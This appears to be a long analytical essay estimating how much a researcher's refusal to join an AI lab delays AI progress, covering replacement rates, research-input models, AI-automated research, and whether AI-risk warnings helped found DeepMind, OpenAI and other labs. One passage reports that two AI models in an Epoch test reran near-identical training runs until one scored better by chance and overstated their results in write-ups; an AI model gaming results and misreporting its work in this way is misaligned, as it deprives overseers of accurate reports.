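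High pay does not settle the question, though. 80,000 Hours infers from high salaries and fast hiring that labs are short of talent, and that supplying more of it would increase the work they do. It is reasonable to infer a shortage, but the size of the increase depends on *d*. Pay and employment at the labs rose together because demand was growing. This indicates that more people will come for more money, but it does not show how many posts labs would cut if pay rose for some other reason. To estimate that, economists need a shift in the supply of researchers while demand stays the same. A sudden change in visa rules might provide one if it affected some labs much more than others.

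Pay could also make us overestimate how hard labs would try to replace someone who leaves AI completely. Ning Mingliang's *Behind the Sky-High Pay of AI Talent* (2026), an essay in Chinese on the business site Huxiu, argues that companies bid according to how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. If so, part of a $100 million offer pays for keeping the researcher away from rivals. When a researcher leaves AI, the old employer loses their work, but no rival gains it. The employer would still want a replacement, but it might not pay $100 million for one.

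Labs may eventually be able to give a missing researcher's tasks to AI agents instead of hiring a replacement. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and Axios reports that some researchers expect automation to weaken their bargaining power. A lab that used agents this way might leave the post empty, and its headcount would stay lower even though little or no research had been lost.

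### When the replacement comes from another lab

A lab that loses a researcher can often hire a replacement from a competitor, which then has a vacancy of its own. In 2026, Lilian Weng said she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, and later the same week she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. According to Axios, she was the fourth co-founder to leave the company within a year. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

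Moves between labs make it easier for a single lab to replace people than for the whole field to do so. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and a 1 percent pay rise at one lab attracts 3 percent more workers, mostly from its rivals. That lab is left with only a seventh of its loss. But if every lab raises pay by 1 percent, none gains an advantage over its rivals, and the rise might attract only 0.3 percent more people from outside the field. The field is then left with more than 60 percent of its loss. The second figure is the one that matters for slowing AI as a whole, but a manager who says "we filled the post in a week" is giving evidence about the first.

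Ning cites figures from the data company People in AI that illustrate the difference. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, despite making some of the largest offers in history. Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 percent over the year, so at least 60 percent of them had arrived in that time. Their median tenure was 0.8 years, but it would have been under a year even if nobody had left, so it doesn't show that Anthropic struggles to keep its staff.

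When a lab fills a vacancy by hiring from another lab, the field may still slow a little. Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. But they can also spread knowledge. Wallstreetcn describes labs as bidding for "recipes", the unwritten knowledge of how to mix data, choose a training method and avoid expensive mistakes. Zhou Chang, who had worked on pretraining at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and helped it make rapid progress on models that handle images and video. If Coxon's old team replaced him with someone from another lab, Anthropic may have gained methods it lacked, which could offset some of the loss of his work.

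### Is the replacement as good?

The formula counts people and treats them all as equally productive. To allow for quality, let *L* be the lasting share and *q* the replacement's output as a fraction of the output of the person who withdrew. The share of that person's work which goes undone is

1 − (1 − L) × q

If one third of the posts that researchers turn down stay empty (*L* = 1/3) and replacements are 80 percent as productive, 47 percent of the work goes undone. Even if the lab fills every post, it loses 20 percent of the work.

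The gap between a lab's first and second choices is probably small for an entry-level job with hundreds of strong applicants, but it could be enormous for top research jobs. The disputed $300 million package would come to $75 million a year, 50 times OpenAI's average stock award. If pay matched output, losing one such person would be like losing 50 average employees. But some of that money may be for the person's fame or for keeping them away from rivals, so 50 is better seen as an upper limit.

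The effect of discouragement therefore depends heavily on who listens. Very able people can refuse most easily because they have the most alternatives. But they would also give up the most money, and people who ask whether to join a lab tend to be near the start of their careers. Coxon, with three years of research on pretraining, was harder to replace than a new graduate, though he wasn't necessarily one of the few hundred people who could lead such work.

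A junior person's refusal might matter more later, when she would have become one of those few hundred. But people gain this expertise at the labs, because only companies with huge clusters of chips can teach someone to train a model on them. ChinaTechNews relayed a recruiter's remark to the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy pretraining. If another graduate takes the job, he also gets the training, and ten years later the field may have the same number of experts. The first graduate's refusal has a lasting effect on expertise only if the post stays empty or her replacement learns less than she would have.

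### Do employers pay more for work that seems immoral?

If discouragement made capabilities work disreputable, labs might have to pay people extra to do it. Tobacco companies warn shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder, and Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused its users' data. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) gives both examples and tests the idea with Swiss wage data and laboratory experiments.

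They first asked 177 Swiss students to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with the wages of about 33,000 workers surveyed from 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for characteristics such as experience, managerial duties and industry size, hourly wages were 14.8 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality. Because the researchers had picked these industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries chosen by assistants who did not know its purpose. The premium was then 7.4 percent using students' ratings and 9.1 percent using ratings from a broadly representative sample. But lending companies, which were among the industries rated immoral, may pay well for other reasons.

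The experiments deal with this problem by changing only the morality of the job. In the first, groups of six participants named the wages they would accept from computerised employers over 15 rounds. Those who got work had to recommend one of ten options to a stranger and state in writing that it was the best for both the stranger and a children's charity. This advice was harmless in the neutral version of the job, but in the immoral version it was a lie, because the option paid the stranger nothing and deprived the charity of one malaria treatment. Wages were persistently higher for the immoral job. Participants who had been more willing to lie in an earlier dice game were more likely to get work, but only when the job was immoral.

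The second experiment comes closer to the graduate's dilemma. Schneider and colleagues fixed the total amount of labour employers would hire, so anyone who refused was certain to be replaced. They also let workers give up some of their pay to reduce the harm they did. A participant who cared only about consequences should have wanted to take the immoral job and do it less harmfully. Morally motivated participants tended to stay out anyway, and wages rose. They seem to have wanted to avoid doing the work themselves, even though refusing could not reduce the total. Someone can therefore withdraw from capabilities work without believing that the lasting share is above zero.

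The extra pay for capabilities work may not last. In another labour-market experiment, the economist Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues found that employers had to pay more for riskier work, but that the premium shrank when workers could move between employers, because those who minded the risk least took the risky jobs. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

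AI labs also differ from tobacco companies in that many applicants admire them. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that people accept lower pay for work they find meaningful. A lab that persuades recruits it is making AI safe may therefore be paying them less than the normal rate. If it lost that reputation, it would have to raise pay to the normal rate before it paid any premium.

A wage premium shows that some people are reluctant, but in the second experiment wages rose while employment could not fall. If stigma raised pay at the labs by 7.4 percent, the labs would employ 3.7 percent fewer people with *d* at 0.5, and only 0.7 percent fewer with *d* at 0.1. Chinese companies are still hiring even though the going rate for an ordinary AI researcher has roughly doubled in the past year.

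## How much does AI progress depend on the number of researchers?

Suppose the graduate turns the job down and the lab leaves the post empty. The lab then has one fewer researcher but the same chips, data and plans for its next model. How much this delays the model depends on how much her work would have added.

### What goes into a better model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI progress down into its inputs. Training compute is the computing power a lab uses to train a finished model, and data is the material the model learns from. Algorithmic efficiency measures how good the lab's methods are, and it doubles when a new method lets the lab reach the same capability with half the training compute. Better methods have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

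Researchers contribute to AI progress mainly by making algorithms more efficient. They think of changes to a training method, write the code to test them, and keep the few that work. These tests need a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

Having one fewer researcher has little direct effect on training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold. If each doubling counts equally, these figures imply that algorithms account for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the combined growth.

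Some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that economists now apply to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is:

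new algorithmic improvements = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the current level of algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is the amount by which A rises in a short period, such as a day. (In the formula for the quality of replacements, L stood for the lasting share.)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the improvements they find. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers increases the improvements by only 41 percent. One reason λ can be below 1 is that two teams sometimes make the same discovery independently. Another is that more researchers have to share the same experimental compute.

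The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if it is above zero, labs need to keep hiring researchers to maintain that pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that labs have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

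If 1 percent of researchers leave, the rate of new improvements immediately falls by about λ percent, where λ is the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to researchers. No one has measured λ well. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) assumes for simplicity that researchers and experimental compute are about equally important, which puts λ at 0.5.

How labs divide their spending gives another rough guide. A lab should hire more researchers until another dollar spent on them yields no more research than a dollar spent on chips. Under standard assumptions, the share of its research budget that goes to researchers then equals the elasticity of research with respect to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models, which would make λ about one third, or less if researchers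 duplicate each other's work. But managers can misjudge how much research their spending buys, and both pay and spending on chips have risen enormously since that estimate came out in 2024.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

A lab that lost many researchers would try to compensate with more computing power. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which labs increase computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power.

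Economists call the two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver for each car on the road.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of four labs: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They put together 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, each with estimates of a lab's number of employees, average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of computing power used for research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If labs responded by giving each researcher far more of it, that would suggest computing power was a good substitute for researchers.

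The labs gave each researcher far more computing power, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. At that value, if researchers became 10 percent more expensive relative to chips, labs would use about 28 percent more computing power per researcher.

But labs may also have needed the extra computing power because the largest models grew enormously over the same period, so each near-frontier experiment required far more of it. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried measuring compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. They then estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

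These two estimates imply very different effects from a large loss of staff. If researchers and computing power start out equally important, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that losing half of the researchers would reduce a lab's research by about 27 percent. The same formula implies that a lab with no researchers at all would still do about a third of its research, so it can't hold for extreme losses.

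If researchers and computing power can't substitute for each other at all (an elasticity of substitution of zero), the effect of losing researchers depends on which input is scarce. A taxi company with drivers waiting for cars can lose a driver without losing any journeys. Similarly, a lab could lose a researcher and do no less research if its remaining staff already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test. But if the lab has computing power to spare, losing 1 percent of its researchers could reduce its research by a full 1 percent.

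A lab that can easily use chips instead of people has less reason to raise pay when researchers withdraw. A larger share of their posts therefore stays empty, but each empty post has less effect on research.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is closer. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio, one to three, for every lab in every year. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the lower estimate, because a fixed ratio means that every lab could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and the analysis was meant to measure how labs varied that number. Calculating the price of computing power differently also reduced the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing power complements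 rather than substitutes.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, partly because of the quality of the data and partly because nobody knows whether the computing power needed for experiments rises as models get larger. The best evidence would come from a lab that randomly varied how many researchers and how much computing power each team got, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. For this report, it would be more useful to ask managers how much progress they would lose with 10 percent fewer researchers.

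### What researchers say holds them back

The best available evidence on which input to AI progress is scarce comes from interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes the interviews, which took place in March 2024. The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would give a lab 900 times as much intellectual labour, while computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

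Most of the five said the main limit on progress was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power. They guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but were very uncertain. If 900 times the labour yields 2 to 20 times the progress, the elasticity averages between 0.10 and 0.44 over that range.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and asked about adding labour, not about losing it. Losing the first few percent of its staff would probably slow a lab more than the last few percent of a 900-fold increase would speed it up. The answers also varied with the kind of work. Small experiments take little computing power, so coding time tends to limit them. One researcher thought fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a model they have already trained, was short of talent more than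 of computing power. The graduate's offer to train larger models is closer to the kind of work where experiments need the most computing power and an extra researcher may help least.

### How long would the delay be?

The Jones model helps to fill in the elasticity in the rough formula for delay. If λ is 0.5 and half of all progress comes from algorithms, then 1 percent fewer researchers means that AI progresses about 0.25 percent more slowly. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and employers replace nobody:

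0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 years = 0.01 years, or about four days

If only a third of the withdrawal lasts, the delay is little more than one day. These numbers are illustrative, and the following table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Delay if nobody is replaced | Delay if a third of the loss lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 10% of researchers withdraw | 37 days | 12 days |
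| λ is 0.1 because experiments are the main limit | 0.7 days | 0.2 days |
| λ is 0.8 | 5.8 days | 1.9 days |
| A quarter of progress comes from algorithms | 1.8 days | 0.6 days |
| Three quarters of progress comes from algorithms | 5.5 days | 1.8 days |
| Dangerous AI is one year away | 0.9 days | 0.3 days |
| Dangerous AI is ten years away | 9.1 days | 3.0 days |

The number of people who withdraw makes the most difference, since a campaign might change how many people listen but one person can't plausibly change λ. The ten-year row probably overstates the effect because it keeps the lasting share at a third, even though labs would have time to train more replacements.

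All of these figures also ignore β, and I would not trust the longer delays for that reason.

A field that has fallen behind still has easier ideas left to find, so it catches up a little. If the number of researchers stays 1 percent lower than it would have been, algorithmic efficiency ends up λ/β percent lower, rather than falling further and further behind.

In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both triple every year, which implies that 1 percent less effort eventually leaves efficiency about 1 percent lower. If researchers account for half of that effort, losing 1 percent of them eventually lowers efficiency by about half a percent. When algorithms and training compute each improve threefold a year, the field makes up half a percent in about 20 hours. Permanently losing 1 percent of researchers would then delay dangerous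 AI by less than a day rather than four days, and the delay would not grow even over ten years.

Much larger withdrawals would still matter. If half of all researchers left for good and nobody replaced them, the original assumptions give a delay of about eight months, or about two months after allowing for β.

### Why some people matter far more

The Jones model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so would most people who have worked in research.

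Estimates from a survey of lab researchers for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, suggest that a lab of only top researchers would progress 2.5 times as fast as a real lab, and 6.25 times as fast as a lab of only median researchers. If λ is 0.5, the lab of median researchers would need 39 times as many people to keep up with the lab of top ones. By the same arithmetic, a top researcher is worth about six of a real lab's average researchers. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 50 average employees that the highest reported pay would suggest.

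Suppose the whole field has 1,000 researchers with the same mix of ability, and those who leave aren't replaced. Under the four-day estimate's other assumptions, losing a median researcher would delay dangerous AI by about an hour and a half, losing an average one by about nine hours, and losing a top one by a little over two days. The average is far above the median because a few people do much of the work. However, these figures rest on researchers' opinions about imaginary labs, and people may give famous colleagues too much credit for work that many others made possible.

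A researcher who invents a key method could matter even more. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024 a new method called Muon cut the training time by 21 percent. A method that did as much for frontier models would be worth more than five weeks of progress at the pace assumed above.

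If the inventor had stayed out of AI, someone else might have found the method six months later, and the field would then have made up those five weeks. The inventor's absence would delay dangerous AI only if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before someone else found the method. This is more likely the closer dangerous AI is.

Besides affecting algorithms, a founder can raise money for training compute, bring in people who would otherwise have worked in other fields, and push rivals to move faster. If one new company made the whole field progress 1 percent faster for four years, dangerous AI would arrive about two weeks sooner. This assumes that nobody else would have started a similar company, which is a much bigger assumption than that a graduate's post would stay empty.

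### What changes when AI does the research?

AI systems now do some of the work that researchers used to do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much difference this makes at one lab. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed around 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

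The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much more research labour Anthropic must have. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. If λ is 0.5, labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an increase of about twelve times. Cotra doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

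After a tenfold increase, the effect of the graduate's refusal depends on how people and AI work together. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, losing 1 percent of researchers still removes 1 percent of the labour, and the estimated delay stays at four days. But if AI agents work independently and supply nine tenths of the labour, losing the same researchers removes only 0.1 percent of it, and the delay falls to about nine hours.

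The delay could also get longer. In Tadepalli's model, research requires completing many tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI labour becomes abundant, those tasks limit total research, which becomes proportional to the number of people available to do them. Losing 1 percent of researchers would then reduce research by nearly 1 percent. With little duplication of work, the estimated delay could double to about a week. However, the model leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of compute would make the number of researchers matter less.

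Agents are still much better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

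*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to invent a new training technique. It compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Sol seems to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not help.

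Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. A lab that relied on them would need people to check everything. Newer models that probably knew the published technique still failed to match it, so Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They tested only one technique, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also warns that the benchmarks on which agents do well consist of narrow tasks with easily verified results.

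If humans still have to decide what to try and spot false results, refusals by experienced researchers will matter most. The graduate might spend her first year on tasks that agents are already learning to do, such as watching training runs, so a lab could manage without her more easily than without Coxon. But AI may soon be able to make these judgements too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

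They also estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without any more people or chips. By their rough calculation, this would happen if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the current figure at around 9 percent and think it has been rising. If it passes the threshold, a lab could keep accelerating with its existing staff, so anyone who wanted to slow the lab by refusing to work there would have to refuse before then.

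## Did warnings about AI risk lead people to found the leading labs?

A graduate who refuses capabilities work removes at most one researcher. A founder can bring in hundreds, so if warnings about AI inspired even a few people to start labs, the warnings may have sped AI up more than all the refusals have slowed it. Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he told Mounk that one lab after another began with the idea that it would be safer, which he likened to "a competitive safety thing".

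The founders talked about the danger of AI, but to show that warnings backfired, we would need to know that fear of it was one of their reasons for starting the labs.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and he was worried about AI well before then. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk on superintelligent machines to about 50 people in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes Legg's closing slide, which was about the early 2020s. In 2011 Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. Asked about the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. According to Mallaby, Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on safety.

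Fear doesn't seem to have first drawn Legg or Hassabis to AI, though. Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he came to expect AGI in the 2020s after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001. Kurzweil, an enthusiast, persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Hassabis had programmed characters for video games as a teenager. By the end of his doctorate he wanted to build AGI to solve science, cure disease and end poverty, according to the Millicosm blog's *Book Review* of Mallaby's history.

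People who warned about AI did connect DeepMind's founders with an early investor. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected AI to transform the world, and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. He introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel, who already donated to the institute. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backers.

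It is less clear that fear motivated Thiel. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's history, says that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have. By late 2012 he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he declined to invest more.

Two other early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, were plainly worried about AI. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, argued in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011) that even an AI that only answered questions could be catastrophic, because it might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out an answer. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk told Hassabis about his plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that it would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and Metz and colleagues write that he soon invested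 so that he could be closer to the technology. This warning led directly to money for capabilities work, although Hassabis, who gave it, was running a company that needed investors.

DeepMind's sale to Google is the best evidence that its founders meant what they said. They insisted on a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Even this evidence is mixed, because Hassabis had other reasons to choose Google. The LessWrong reviewer writes that Google credibly promised him enough computing power, and that he rejected Mark Zuckerberg for failing to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

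Legg had also heard a case for leaving AGI alone, and it didn't stop him. In 2009 he wrote that the Singularity Institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could make it safe. He thought this approach was almost certain to fail. He preferred to fund several promising teams, study safety in the background, and concentrate on it once a team was making serious progress. DeepMind's early hiring followed roughly this order. Legg told Patel that the company made its first safety hire around 2013, and that the person agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities work would hurt his career.

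There is strong evidence that Legg feared AI, but only weak evidence that fear led to DeepMind's founding. Warnings about AI risk did help the founders meet and raise money, and they influenced the terms of the company's sale.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is a better example, because its two best-known founders, Musk and Sam Altman, were not AI researchers and could easily have stayed out of the field. Both had accepted the warnings by 2015. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book about how machines far smarter than people might escape human control, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman praised the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

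On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, could start a Manhattan Project for AI, and thought it could get many of the top 50 or so people to join. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email.

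In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would try to create the first general AI, safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would govern it. Musk replied that he agreed with everything. Altman still wanted AI to be regulated, but he proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way. He could then release it, saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed.

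These emails are the clearest evidence that fear of AI helped create a frontier lab. Altman raised the possibility of stopping AI, dismissed it without giving an argument, and immediately turned to building AI. But he was writing to a billionaire who was publicly known to fear AI, and whose money and reputation he wanted. He therefore had good reason to present the new lab as an answer to that fear, whatever other reasons he had for starting it.

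Musk's fear centred on Google, which had bought DeepMind after he tried to buy it himself. In February 2016, in reply to a question about salaries, he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. He concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to get the best people. OpenAI already existed by then, so he no longer needed to persuade his colleagues to start it.

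Ten years later, Musk gave a simpler account in court. He had sued OpenAI, Altman and others for betraying OpenAI's founding mission as a nonprofit, and the trial began in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said he then looked for the opposite of Google and settled on an open-source nonprofit.

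The emails don't fit this story well. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the lab and Musk had agreed to his plan. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, which would fit better. Musk also had doubts about the nonprofit from the beginning. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

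OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had really wanted control. OpenAI (2024) says that in 2017 he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and that he left after the other founders refused. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk answered that his stake would have shrunk as the company took on more shareholders, PBS reported.

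Musk's demand for control is consistent with a sincere fear of AI, since someone who believed that AI could kill everyone and trusted only himself with it would also demand control. The trial could not easily separate such fear from a desire for power, and both sides had legal reasons to exaggerate. Musk's case depended on the claim that he had paid for a charity devoted to safety, while OpenAI needed the jury to see him as a rival who had lost a power struggle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that evidence submitted before the trial supports a more modest claim, that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

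In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky was by then among OpenAI's harshest critics, so Altman was crediting him with helping to create an organization he criticized. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) shortens the remark to the claim that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, which makes it sound like ordinary praise.

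Metz and colleagues support the part about DeepMind's funding. The main evidence for the part about OpenAI is Altman's word. He didn't mention Yudkowsky in his May and June 2015 emails to Musk, but he could have picked up Yudkowsky's ideas from Bostrom's book, which draws on them.

### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Dario Amodei led the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He thought OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which planned to build AI under very tight controls. Tallinn led its first large funding round, worth $124 million, and within about two years the company had accepted investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

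Amodei's group risked their jobs in their failed appeal to the board, which is good evidence that they sincerely distrusted OpenAI's leaders. But Amodei was already doing capabilities work at one of the world's most advanced labs. Fear of AI, or of Altman, affected where his group worked and gave the field another competitor, but the founders would have been doing capabilities work anyway.

The same is true of Ilya Sutskever, who was a leading AI researcher at Google before he helped found OpenAI. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, and in June 2024 he started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not distract it. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They clearly stated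 a safety motive in public, but a new company would also need to do so to attract researchers who were unhappy at OpenAI. There is no private record like the 2015 emails to compare with their public statement.

The evidence is weakest for xAI. Musk had talked about the danger of AI since he met Hassabis in 2012, and he presented xAI as a safer, more truthful alternative to OpenAI. OpenAI dates xAI's beginning to March 2023, the same month Musk signed an open letter calling on every lab to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would have helped xAI, which had yet to train its first model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt argued at the trial that Musk acted only once ChatGPT had taken off. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that the only way to stop AI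 from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company.

### How a warning recruits competitors

Warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI will work and be extremely powerful. In 2010 most scientists and investors believed neither. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers" and he valued people who were comfortable thinking about it. People who took the danger seriously were therefore also the most likely to join or fund an AGI company, which is why an introduction from Yudkowsky was so useful to DeepMind.

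This part of the mechanism mattered less once AI began to work, because large companies no longer needed to hear warnings about AI to see that it was valuable. Around the end of 2012, Google bid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after they had trained a program to recognise objects in photographs.

Believing that AI is powerful and dangerous isn't enough to make someone compete, since it is also a good reason to stay away. The other ingredient is distrust of whoever is ahead. Suppose a would-be founder thinks that the leading lab's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability *r*, and that her own would do so with a lower probability *o*. If she enters, she has a chance *f* of getting there first, but the competition makes everyone hurry and adds *a* to the overall risk. The risk is *r* if she stays out. If she enters, it is

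f × o + (1 − f) × r + a

Entering lowers the risk only if

f × (r − o) > a

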